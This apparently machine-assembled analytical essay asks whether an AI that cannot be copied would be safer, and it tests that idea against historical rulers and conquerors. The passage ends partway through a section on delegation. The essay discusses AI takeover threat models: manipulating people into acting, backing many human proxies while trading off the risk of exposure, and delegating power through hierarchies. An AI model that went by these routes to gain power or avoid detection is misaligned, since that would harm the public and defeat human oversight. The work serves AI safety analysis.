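# Human Power as Evidence on Whether an AI That Cannot Be Copied Would Be Safer

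## The claim that an AI tied to one body would be safer

Today's AI models are digital files, so a company can copy a model to any suitable machine and keep running it when another machine fails. Mortal computation is a way of building computers whose learning is tied to one physical device and is lost when that device fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and has since won a Nobel Prize, introduced the term in 2022. His account has led to the suggestion that an AI that exists on one piece of hardware, and that nobody can copy, might be less dangerous than the models in use today.

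Humans are already tied to one body each. Most never hold much power, but a few have ruled continents or caused the deaths of millions by working through organizations, delegating, recruiting and persuading. Whether their record counts against the claim that an AI tied to one body would be safer depends first on which abilities the restriction would take away from the AI.

### What copying gives a digital model

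A neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's outputs, and almost everything the model learns is stored in them. Since the weights are digital, a computer can copy them exactly, and any machine that runs the same instructions will produce the same behavior from them. An instance is one running copy of a model, and an operator can start as many as the available hardware will hold.

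The obvious benefit of copying is that ten thousand instances can do ten thousand jobs at the same time, in different places. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, a philosophical paper on what an AI seizure of power would involve, expects AI systems to spread through phones, computers, televisions and cars until they perhaps outnumber people. An operator who has kept a backup can also restore a model on new hardware, whereas a person who dies cannot be restored. Hinton made this point at a conference in May 2023, saying "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

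The benefit that most concerns Hinton is pooled learning. Suppose that $n$ instances start from the same weights $w$. Each studies a different share of the data and arrives at its own small change to the weights, $\Delta_i$. The operator then averages the changes and gives every instance the result:

$$w' = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

When copies of a model average their weights, each gains some of what the others learned without having seen their data. People cannot share knowledge this way. In a July 2025 interview reproduced in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton estimated that a sentence conveys about 100 bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights share trillions of bits when they average. By these figures, one round of averaging transfers as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person speaking one sentence every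 five seconds about 1,600 years. This surely overstates the gap in useful knowledge, because many of the bits in a weight change are redundant and a good sentence draws on what the listener already knows, but the gap is very large even if the true figure is far lower.

### Why a mortal device cannot pass on its weights

Averaging and backup both require each weight to do the same job in every copy. Digital hardware guarantees this, but the guarantee takes energy and precise manufacturing. An analog computer represents a value by a physical magnitude such as a voltage or a current, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), and it can use far less energy for some computations. But it can't guarantee that a weight will do the same job in every copy, because no two analog devices come out of the factory quite alike.

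One response is to fight the differences. Another, which Hinton describes in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, is to let the learning process exploit them, as a brain presumably does. But backpropagation, the standard training method, needs an accurate description of what every unit did, because it works backward through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. Nobody has such a description for analog hardware. *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (2025) calls errors in measuring and adjusting the components "generic and unavoidable". Hinton's 2022 paper offered a substitute, the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network sees real data in one pass and false data in the other, and each layer learns to respond differently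 to the two. This procedure can tune a device whose inner workings are partly unknown.

The drawback is that the weights don't work on other devices. A device's output is $f(x; w, q)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ the learned weights and $q$ the physical quirks of that device. Training finds a $w_1$ that works well with $q_1$. Loading $w_1$ onto a second device gives $f(x; w_1, q_2)$, a combination that nobody trained. Averaging weights across devices fails for the same reason, because each device's weights were trained to work with different quirks. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes the 2022 paper's conclusion that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" and that the computation "dies with the hardware".

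Knowledge can still leave the device, though more slowly, if a newer machine learns to mimic the older one's outputs. Engineers call this distillation, and Hinton likens it to education, "a slow and painful process". The newer machine doesn't become a copy of the older one, just as a student doesn't become a copy of the lecturer.

Not every analog chip is mortal in this sense. In one common arrangement, described in *Beyond Silicon* (2026), engineers train the network on ordinary digital processors while simulating the target chip's noise, then set the chip's physical conductances to match the finished weights. The original file remains on a server, so they can load the same weights onto a hundred chips. A typical loading procedure writes a weight, reads it back and corrects it, and *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody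 can write a weight accurately without being able to read it accurately. The barrier to copying therefore comes from learning on the device itself, with its quirks, and not from analog circuitry alone.

The barrier to copying may also be weaker than the word "mortal" suggests. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that outsiders do not fully know, because they do not know the device's quirks. On the ontic reading, it escapes some of the constraints that define ordinary computation. The theory that Ulmann and colleagues review gives some support to the epistemic reading, at least for electronic devices, because an analog machine that has to tolerate small disturbances, as any real one does, computes exactly the functions that a digital machine can. If the epistemic reading is completely right, only ignorance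 of $q$ protects a mortal device from duplication, and better instruments would erode that protection. A forum contributor, the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, expects engineers to get a closer replica by combining a scan of the chip with distillation than by distillation alone. They might need to do this only once, because if a digital model learned to imitate the analog one well enough, its weights could be copied as easily as any other file.

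A one-body limit is any rule or physical fact that confines an AI to a single device, with no duplicates or backups. Mortal hardware would impose the limit by physics, more or less firmly. A law or company policy could impose it on a digital model, but a single theft or act of disobedience would end it. These doubts about enforcement are real, but they are separate from the question of whether the limit, once in force, would make an AI safe. To examine that question, this section assumes the limit holds completely. The AI is then a non-copyable mind, meaning that nobody can duplicate its knowledge and character onto other hardware, as is true of every human.

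### Hinton's reason for alarm, and his remark about Washington

Hinton's worry about digital AI starts from the ability of thousands of identical agents to study thousands of datasets and combine what they learn. He argues in his lecture abstract that digital computation is therefore probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and may soon produce something much more intelligent than people. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could stop such a system if it ever wanted control. The blogger yschoe (2024), who took notes on one of his lectures, copied an overview slide that lists the difference between digital and analog networks and "why this difference is so scary".

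The safety case for a one-body AI reverses this reasoning. Devices that differ physically cannot merge what they learn, so no single one should build up the enormous stock of knowledge that makes digital AI frightening. This argument concerns only how an AI becomes so capable, not what a capable AI could do from inside one machine. It may also be flawed, since a mortal device could presumably learn from a digital teacher by distillation and so receive much of the pooled knowledge. When Hinton discusses remedies, he tends to talk about motives instead of hardware. He writes in his abstract that the most urgent research question is how to ensure that AI systems never want to take control, and Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025) reported that in August 2025 he was urging companies to give their models "maternal instincts".

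But at EmTech Digital on 3 May 2023 (Fortune, 2023), the same conference where he spoke of immortality, Hinton also said that an AI that had read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote would know how to manipulate people. "Even if they can't directly pull levers," he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". In Brown's account, he added that anyone able to manipulate people "can invade a building in Washington" without ever going there, presumably a reference to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

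That scenario doesn't require copying, because one manipulator can stay where it is and get other people to invade. The manipulator could be a persuasive device with a network connection or a human politician with a microphone. The two remarks are compatible, since pooled learning might be how the manipulator became so skilled, but they locate the danger at different points. Limiting an AI to one body would address the danger near its source if most of it comes from rapid growth in capability. But if most of it comes from what a persuasive mind can get others to do, much of the danger would remain, and the careers of human rulers become relevant evidence.

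### What counts as dangerous power

Dangerous power here means enough control over other people and resources to cause mass death or to rule a society against its will. This definition excludes wealth, fame and ordinary office. It also excludes some outcomes that worry people about AI, such as humans gradually losing influence over the direction of civilization.

Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do things they would not otherwise do, from power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Either can easily exist without the other. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they accept it for their own good, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power-over. Domination always has a victim, but a gain in power-to need not. For example, a researcher who cures a disease gains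 power-to through the money the cure earns, and takes nothing from the patients.

Ruling a society against its will is domination by definition, but mass death can result from either power-to or power over others. Somebody who releases a pathogen may need only power-to, in the form of a laboratory and the skill to use it, while a ruler who starts a war needs millions of people to act on orders. Each kind of power can also be converted into the other. As Bales notes, control over people's physical and intellectual labor is itself a form of power-to, because it makes many more things achievable. Humans have relied almost entirely on this conversion to act on a large scale, because even a conqueror can do little without other people's labor.

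An AI might not need the conversion. Bales points out that some systems would be too weak to control people, while a system strong enough to do everything better by itself would have little use for human labor and little to fear from human resistance. Power over people would be most useful to a system somewhere in between. The one-body limit probably widens that middle range, because an AI that cannot copy itself has more work to hand to others, and for longer. The limit would therefore tend to push an ambitious AI toward the methods of human rulers. This doesn't settle whether an AI would be ambitious. Bales assumes that AI systems will seek power in order to ask what would follow, and his own guess is that they will not seek it insatiably.

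### The argument from human power

The counterargument to the one-body proposal is short enough to number.

1. Nobody can copy a human mind. People have no duplicates and no backups, and they cannot merge what they have learned.
2. Some humans have nonetheless gained dangerous power.
3. Therefore, being non-copyable does not by itself prevent a mind from gaining dangerous power.

The argument is valid, and both premises are almost certainly true. A parent, a teacher or a party school can pass on beliefs and habits, but that is the slow education Hinton describes, not duplication. Stalin alone is enough to support the second premise, because the conclusion denies a universal claim and so needs only one counterexample.

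The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. It is about minds in general, and to reach AI the argument needs a further premise:

4. An AI under the one-body limit could use the routes to power that those humans used.

The fourth step is open to dispute, and someone can consistently reject it while accepting the first three. Followers might not obey a machine as they obeyed a general. Human rulers could appear before crowds in person, and they had legal standing and families and comrades who were loyal to them long before they held power. On the other hand, an AI might think faster than any ruler and keep track of far more subordinates.

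How much damage the argument does also depends on which version of the proposal it meets. The strong claim is that the one-body limit makes an AI safe. The weak claim is that the limit lowers the danger. Let $D$ be the event that an AI gains dangerous power and $L$ the condition that the limit holds. The strong claim is that $P(D \mid L)$ is close to zero. The weak claim is only that

$$P(D \mid L) < P(D \mid \text{not } L).$$

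Human history is direct evidence against the strong claim, at least as a claim about non-copyable minds in general. Its defenders can reply that famous rulers are rare exceptions among billions of people who never came close to such power, and the choice of cases does matter. But an AI developer who relied on the strong claim would be assuming that the AI resembles most people rather than the rulers. Since both groups are confined to one body, that assumption is about the AI's talents and circumstances.

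History offers much less evidence against the weak claim, which compares a world with the limit to a world without it, because no human has ever been copyable. Nobody knows what Napoleon would have done with a thousand copies of himself, though it is hard to believe that he would have done less harm. The weak claim is therefore plausible, but it leaves open how much the limit would reduce the risk. Hinton estimates about a 20% chance of catastrophe from AI within 20 years, which he calls a gut feeling. Reducing that to either 19% or 1% would satisfy the weak claim, but only the reduction to 1% would justify giving up much to get it. The limit would require giving up a lot. By Hinton's account, a mortal machine forgoes both pooled learning and backpropagation, which scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

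### Three kinds of copying

The size of the reduction depends partly on what a ruler or an AI needs copies of. "Copying" covers three different things, and the one-body limit affects each differently.

Rulers can copy their words, orders and procedures without copying their minds. Ten million people can hear the same radio address at once, and every tax office in a country can apply the same printed regulation. Rulers have used this kind of copying for as long as there have been scribes, and limiting an AI to one body would not prevent it. An AI on a single device could send a million letters in an afternoon.

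Copying workers means duplicating minds that serve the power-seeker. For example, a company could be staffed by ten thousand instances of one AI model, all with the same skills and dispositions. No human ruler has had workers like these. Rulers recruit soldiers and officials one at a time, train them imperfectly and then worry about their loyalty.

Copying of the power-seeker means duplicating the mind that seeks power. An AI would do this if it ran a copy of itself in every ministry of a government, or if it came back from a backup after its operators shut it down. Human history has no examples of this either, because even a dictator's loyal deputy is a different person.

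By definition, an AI tied to one body cannot be copied, but whether its workers could be copied depends on how widely the limit applies. If every AI were tied to one body, a power-seeking AI would have to rely on human helpers and other machines that cannot be copied. If the limit applied only to one system, or to one company's systems, a power-seeking AI under that limit could still hire thousands of instances of ordinary digital models, giving it a staff that no human ruler has ever had.

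## Choosing human cases that can test the claim

Every human ruler has had only one body, so any ruler's career could test the claim that this limit makes a mind safe. But a famous career is weaker evidence than it seems, and the answer can depend heavily on which rulers are in the sample.

### What one success can prove

If somebody with no special start in life ends up ruling a country by a certain route, such as leading a coup, we learn that the route exists for a mind without copies, but almost nothing about how often it works. If $n$ people try it and $s$ of them succeed, the success rate is $s/n$, and a biography of a conqueror adds one to $s$ without giving any idea of $n$. Ten biographies could come from 20 attempts, of which half succeeded, or from 20,000 attempts, of which one in 2,000 did.

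One human success is enough to answer someone who thinks the limit on copying makes dangerous power impossible. But the strong claim is only that the limit makes such power very unlikely, and in testing that claim, failures matter as much as successes. Even a low success rate wouldn't settle whether the limit makes AI safe, because the number of attempts matters too. If each AI under the limit had a 1 in 2,000 chance of gaining such power, and companies built 10,000 of them, about five would succeed.

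Famous cases also mislead about causes. Most conquerors were bold, but studying them alone can't show that boldness helped, because the people who starved on the march or died in their first battle may have been just as bold. The right comparison group is everyone who tried the same route with similar means, but that group is hard to assemble. Conspirators who give up early leave few documents, while successful ones can commission histories, so a count of failures based on books is probably too low.

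### Three conquests as precedents for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo drew a lesson about AI from three early sixteenth-century conquests. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely effects of AI, and warned readers that he was not a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, without legal authority. He reached the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he marched to the coast, defeated it and absorbed the survivors. In mid-1520 the people of the capital drove him out, and he lost many of his men. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to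 the Aztecs, and began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, agreed to a meeting because Pizarro promised that he came in peace. Pizarro captured him in an ambush at the meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards didn't gain complete control until 1572.

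Kokotajlo's third conqueror is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean and had largely done so by 1513. He usually had about a thousand soldiers. Like the other two, he found allies by exploiting local conflicts, but his opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo infers from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it is short of resources, knows little about the place and is divided by infighting. He attributes the success partly to technology and otherwise to "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which the invaders had acquired from earlier conquests and their opponents had had no chance to learn. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have taken Mexico. He concludes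 that an AI takeover might not need any new physical technology. He describes a possible war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. This scenario does not require an adviser to exist in more than one copy.

Kokotajlo's numbers for the siege of Tenochtitlán mostly match those of Matthew Restall, a historian at Penn State. Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers and that about 1,000 of them were there at the end. Kokotajlo's figures put the Spanish share between 0.5% (1,000 out of 201,000) and 1.2% (1,000 out of 81,000), so it exceeds 1% only near the low end of his estimate of the attacking force.

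Restall disagrees about what the numbers mean. Most of the attackers were subjects of the empire they were attacking, and they came and went as they judged best. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle in late June 1521, tens of thousands of native fighters went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were losing. On the day the city fell, two native city-states were poised to dominate the region, and the Spaniards were very far from controlling Mexico. Campaigns continued for another 26 years. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* calls the conquest in many respects a civil war between natives. According to HistoryNet, Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky. He also thinks the idea of an astonishing victory against the odds comes largely from veterans who wrote to promote themselves, which is a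 good reason to distrust such accounts.

Kicza (1992), in *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*, gives Cortés more credit as a ruler, writing that he had nearly total authority in Mexico until a royal court arrived in 1528. The two historians may disagree less than they seem to, since Kicza compares Cortés with Spanish crown officials and Restall compares the Spaniards with native powers. If Restall is right, Cortés is poor evidence that one mind can command 100,000 people, but better evidence that an outsider can profit from a war that other people already want to fight. That lesson is arguably more worrying, because it requires less of the outsider.

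### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking. He replied that three conquerors from one small region, within a few years of each other, took on three separate empires, and that dozens of less successful conquerors followed them. He denied that these were a few successes among many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He added that he had predicted a third story of this kind would exist and then found Albuquerque, whom he had not heard of on the morning he began to write. The prediction is some evidence against cherry-picking, but he was looking for a success, and someone doing that will find one no matter how many other attempts failed.

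Many expeditions failed. Calusa warriors killed Juan Ponce de León in Florida in 1521, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. Sickness and attacks destroyed the settlement that Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded on the Georgia coast in 1526. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, lost his own expedition in 1528 after a shipwreck near present-day Galveston. Kicza reports that disease, attacks and famine killed most members of Pedro de Mendoza's expedition to the Río de la Plata in South America, including Mendoza, within a year. According to *The Western Invasion*, powerful native peoples defeated the invaders of Florida, who often had hundreds of soldiers with muskets, horses and armor.

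The most informative failure is Hernando de Soto's. He spent the fortune he had made in the conquest of Peru on what History News Network describes as the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the region. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, hoping to find another Peru, fought his way through the southeast for three years, and died in 1542 without finding one. De Soto had the technology and experience that Kokotajlo credits for the successes, and more than three times as many men as Pizarro, so those advantages were not enough.

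Kicza's account suggests that the method also depended on finding a society that could be controlled through one captive. He writes that from the conquest of the Canary Islands onward, the standard Spanish approach was to capture the local headman and rule through him and the existing hierarchy. He notes that expeditions had little success against desert, mountain and jungle peoples on the frontiers, who presumably had no such person to capture. If that is the explanation, a highly centralized society may be easier for a small group to take over than a loose one, even though it has far more soldiers.

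His account also makes the successes look less like the work of genius. The chronicles of the time did not treat the seizure of Montezuma or Atahualpa as a great innovation. The men at Atahualpa's capture included artisans, merchants and clerks, and few members of such expeditions had ever been soldiers. They had a procedure that had passed from one expedition to the next. This was the copying of messages and rules described in the previous section, which a one-body limit does not prevent. It also supports Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered more than talent.

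Kicza names the campaigns of Cortés, Pizarro, Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada and Pedro de Valdivia among the major ones on the mainland, and all four leaders took territory. Counting the five failures above, four of nine attempts succeeded. This rate is rough, because the sample is small and forgotten expeditions probably did worse, but it is far higher than one in 2,000. Kokotajlo was wrong that there were few failures, though the successes weren't flukes either.

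That rate applies only to people who already had ships, steel, credit and a tested method. The success rate among everyone in Spain, Mexico and Peru who wanted to rule must have been tiny. Which rate is relevant to an AI depends on what the AI would start with. A system in charge of a company's accounts and correspondence looks more like the leader of an expedition, while one that only answers questions about recipes looks more like the rest of the population.

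### Disease and the crown

Several readers objected that disease rather than cunning explains the conquests in the Americas. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that epidemics had left the native states in such disarray that their fall shows little about the abilities of small groups. Kokotajlo at first restricted his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the restriction after reading three long history books.

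Kokotajlo's main reply, in a later discussion, was that smallpox reached Mexico with the force that came to arrest Cortés and spread only after Cortés had seized the emperor, lost him and fled the city. Smallpox killed Cortés's native allies too. Kokotajlo also argued that even if an epidemic had cut an empire's strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have faced impossible odds on paper, so something else must have helped them. Barnett answered that a state that loses most of its people isn't equivalent to a state one-tenth the size, because its chain of command may collapse.

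The objection is moderately strong for Mexico, where the defenders of the capital were fighting starvation and smallpox as well as the besiegers. It is stronger for Peru, where both the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro. Kokotajlo's fallback position is that a small group with modest advantages can dominate a much larger society when that society is in disorder. This conclusion is weaker, but disorder is common, and an AI that could wait for disorder would not need to cause it.

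Disease played no part in Albuquerque's campaign, and Kokotajlo uses this to show that disease was not essential to such conquests. But Albuquerque was serving a king, had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and wanted ports rather than empires. So the case that best survives the objection about disease is also the most open to the objection that a state, rather than one man, did the conquering.

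The crown did much less for Cortés and Pizarro. Kicza describes the royal government's role in these expeditions as sporadic and then negligible. The leader usually sold or mortgaged his property to pay for the venture, merchants and officials lent the rest, and the participants took shares in the proceeds. The king first heard of some expeditions when an agent arrived in Spain asking him to approve a conquest. Still, the conquerors depended on a colonial economy for weapons and supplies, and Kokotajlo concedes that their claim to represent a powerful state may have been crucial in getting them an audience with the emperors. An AI would need some substitute for that claim, though it might easily find one if it worked for a well-known company.

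### Luck, and backing many people at once

A more general objection is that conquerors and dictators were lucky. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how persuasive an AI would have to be to gain power, began as a conversation about this. The essayist's friend held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice new tricks, adapt and push back, so nobody gets control of a society easily. The essayist replied that if historical figures could do it, so could a superintelligent AI, by choosing one or more human proxies and helping them take over a nation.

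The essayist thinks that Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte had enough power, even if other people always kept it from being complete, since twentieth-century dictators could order the building of whatever their armies needed, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. The essayist seems right, because dangerous power doesn't require complete control.

Luck is harder to dismiss. Perhaps Lenin and Hitler happened to live when their societies were breaking down, and nobody could have steered toward such a moment. The essayist gives three answers. Leninism consists largely of advice on how to destabilize a society. An AI could also fail for years, as Lenin did, until a war or other crisis gave it an opening. Finally, an open desire for power is far more common among dictators than among other people, and some dictators wrote theirs down years before they got power. The essayist takes this as evidence that they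 were doing something that worked.

The last answer shows that ambition helps people gain power, but not that ambitious people usually succeed. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a billion adults has this kind of ambition, and that 90 of the 100 people who become dictators have it. Then only 90 of the 100,000 ambitious people succeed, which is fewer than one in a thousand. The trait multiplies a person's chances by about 90,000, but almost everyone who has it still fails. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

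The essayist accepts that most such people fail and proposes a portfolio. A patient actor could back many human proxies and put more effort into those who make progress. If each proxy has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one proxy succeeds is about 10% with 100 proxies and about 63% with 1,000. A mind confined to one body could use this many proxies, in principle, because doing so requires copying neither itself nor its workers. The portfolio is therefore the best answer to the luck objection, and it makes a low success rate much less reassuring.

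But the formula assumes that a failed proxy does the backer no harm and doesn't affect the other proxies' chances. A failed proxy might expose the backer, and a society that has caught one conspiracy will watch for the next. If each proxy has a 1% chance of exposing the whole scheme, a backer with 100 proxies stays hidden only about 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 almost never does. The need for secrecy would therefore limit the number of proxies well before money did.

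A further difficulty is that successful proxies may break away from their backer, as they did in the Spanish conquest. Colonial governors had something close to a portfolio, since they authorized expedition after expedition and sometimes helped to pay for them. By Kicza's account, an expedition that found rich territory normally repudiated the governor, founded a town, had the town declare itself independent and asked the king to approve. Cortés did this to the governor of Cuba. The king usually sided with the winner, since there was little else he could do, but he still received his standard fifth of the proceeds because the winner needed his approval. An AI that backed human proxies would probably end up in the governor's position unless it had something, such as advice or surveillance, that a successful proxy couldn't do without.

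### Why most ambitious people fail

The same record supports a more reassuring reading. Far more clever and ambitious people served a term in office, ran a business or went to prison than seized power as Cortés did. A reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why small groups don't take over countries more often today, and suggested that strong nations would punish the attempt, that people with power don't want to risk it and that there is little to gain. Reasons like these can keep even a clever and capable person from trying.

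Robin Hanson, an economist, made a version of this argument about AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that people would gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals and seek influence. Hanson treated this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims instead of their own. Because the person in charge (the principal) can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn extra, which economists call agency rents.

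Hanson argues that the rents should grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If agents do twice as much, they gain about twice as much and the principal loses about twice as much, but the principal is still better off overall. A catastrophe would require the losses to grow far faster than the benefits. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but they haven't found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents are still modest. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom would do better with capable advisers than with dull ones.

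Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483, and his uncle Richard, who was governing on his behalf, took the crown for himself within three months. This shows that a regent can take power from the ruler he serves. It doesn't refute Hanson, whose claim is about averages, and many child monarchs kept their thrones. Both sides would need to know how often capable regents took the throne, and whether less capable ones did so less often.

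Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that the economics provides little evidence for or against Christiano's fear. They asked Christiano, who told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and the harm would come later, from what the systems did with their wealth. The theory doesn't measure that harm. In Carlier and Davidson's example, if an agent buys a gun with her earnings and shoots the principal, the principal is much worse off, but agency rents don't include that loss.

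They also found that economists had rarely studied principals who are less capable than their agents. After a long search that included asking specialists, they knew of only two papers with a less rational principal. Most models assume that courts can enforce contracts, which might not be true with a very powerful AI. Small changes in the models' assumptions can also change their results greatly. Above all, nearly every model assumes that the principal knows everything the agent could do. If she has overlooked a disastrous option, she may reward the agent for taking it. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that economists may have paid this conclusion little attention because it follows so directly.

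Atahualpa's capture fits this gap closely. He had an army and Pizarro had 168 men, but the Spaniards routinely seized rulers at peaceful meetings, and Atahualpa apparently did not expect it. Hanson's argument is probably sound where each side knows what the other might do, which is how rivals of similar ability contain most ambitious people. It is much weaker where one side has a method the other has never encountered. Whether people would be in Atahualpa's position with an AI depends on how well they understand it, and limiting the AI to one body doesn't improve their understanding.

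A limit on copying could make an AI harder to manage in one respect. Carlier and Davidson note that copying might keep rents low, because a principal could choose the cheapest of many otherwise identical AI agents. An AI that nobody can copy is unique, which Hanson lists among the things that make an agent harder to control, and its employer can't threaten to replace it with an equally good one. But it also has no identical copies to conspire with, and Hanson's list includes ease of coordination too. This benefit is probably larger, since a conspiracy among thousands of instances is worse than one overpaid adviser, but it might not be for a company that has come to depend on a single irreplaceable system.

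### Tests for a historical case

A case should pass these tests before it counts as evidence on the one-body limit:

1. The person gained dangerous power, and not just wealth, fame or a few trading ports. Albuquerque is doubtful on this test, though he did take whole cities.
2. The person started without it. A hereditary king, or a general whom a strong state put in charge of its army, began with an organization that other people had built. The larger that inheritance, the less the case shows about what one mind can do.
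3. The evidence that this person was in control does not rest mainly on the person's own account, or on accounts by admirers. For Cortés it did for a long time.
4. The conditions that helped could plausibly help an AI. Civil wars and resentful subjects are common enough. An epidemic to which only the invaders are immune is not, unless the AI can make one.
5. If the case is supposed to show that a route is likely to work, and not merely that it can, it comes with a count of the people who tried the same route with similar means and failed.

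## Working out how far one mind can delegate

Pizarro did little of the work of conquering Peru himself. He was dangerous because 168 men followed his orders, and because Inca officials did too once he held their emperor captive. Delegation lets a mind in a single body act through other people in many places at once. A leader who deals with everyone personally may direct a few dozen people, but a hierarchy can extend one person's decisions to hundreds of thousands. Its reach depends mainly on how many people each superior can direct and how much of the leader's intention is lost at each level.

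### How a hierarchy carries out one decision

Suppose a ruler wants a share of the grain from every farm in a country. He can't visit them all, so he appoints eight regional heads. Each of them appoints eight deputies, who each appoint eight of their own, and so on until the lowest officials have only a few farms each. The ruler has chosen just eight people, but he can dismiss any of them, and they can dismiss the people below them, so everyone in the chain has some reason to care what he wants.

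The order gains detail as it goes down. A regional head receives a total and divides it among districts, and the official at the bottom gets a list of farms and a number of sacks. Reports lose detail on the way up because each superior condenses eight into one. Salaries hold the arrangement together by giving officials time for the job and something to lose. Cortés had no such hold on his native allies, who could leave whenever the siege of Tenochtitlán went badly.

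The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why such arrangements last. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, describes the officials in his model as full-time professionals who get their posts through qualifications and performance and work under written rules with a clear division of labor. The extracts in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* add that a modern office depends on its files. Together these features make office-holders replaceable. When a tax collector dies, the successor takes over the same district, files and rules, and the farmers owe the same taxes as before.

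Weber also writes in *Bureaucracy* that higher offices supervise lower ones, and that people can appeal a lower office's decision to the office above it. Appeals presumably help the ruler as well as the farmer, because a farmer cheated by an official will report things the official would hide. Weber thought that a fully developed hierarchy of offices is "monocratically organized", with one person in charge instead of a committee. He found the same principle in states, churches, large parties and private companies, so someone who wants to delegate on a large scale doesn't have to invent the method.

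Written rules matter most to a leader with little time. The sociologist Robert Merton, in a discussion of Weber posted by Rogers State University, notes that general rules remove the need to issue specific instructions for each case. A ruler who had to settle every grain dispute personally would have no time for other work.

### The arithmetic of layers

Let $s$ be the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one superior, and let $L$ be the number of layers below the leader. If every superior has the same span, the bottom layer contains $s^L$ workers. With $s = 8$ and $L = 6$, there are 262,144 workers, and 37,448 managers fill the five layers between them and the leader.

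Not all of that effort serves the leader. Subordinates misunderstand orders, shirk, or follow aims of their own. Control loss is the share of the leader's intention that disappears at each layer. If each layer passes on a share $a$, the effective force is

$$F = (a \cdot s)^L,$$

which is the number of perfectly obedient workers who would accomplish as much for the leader. The table shows how the losses build up when the span is eight.

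| Layers | Workers | Effective at $a = 0.9$ | Effective at $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 52 | 41 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 2,687 | 1,678 |
| 6 | 262,144 | about 139,000 | about 69,000 |

A loss of 20% at each layer wastes about three quarters of the workers over six layers. The leader still ends up with the equivalent of 69,000 obedient people and could get more by adding a layer, since each new layer multiplies the effective force by $a \cdot s$, which is 6.4 here. Control loss alone would stop this growth only if $a$ fell below one eighth, so that a superior got less out of eight subordinates than one perfect subordinate would provide.

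The formula is crude. Nobody has measured $a$ for most organizations, and it surely varies with the task, since counting sacks is easier to check than winning over a village. The formula also treats lost effort as if it vanished, when some of it may go into projects the leader never wanted, which can be worse than idleness.

### What limits a firm in Williamson's model

If adding layers always increases the leader's effective force, it isn't obvious why companies ever stop growing. The economist Oliver Williamson offered an answer that depends on wages in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He used the same compounding loss but added the payroll and the value of what the workers produce. Managers in his model do no productive work, and they earn more at each level up.

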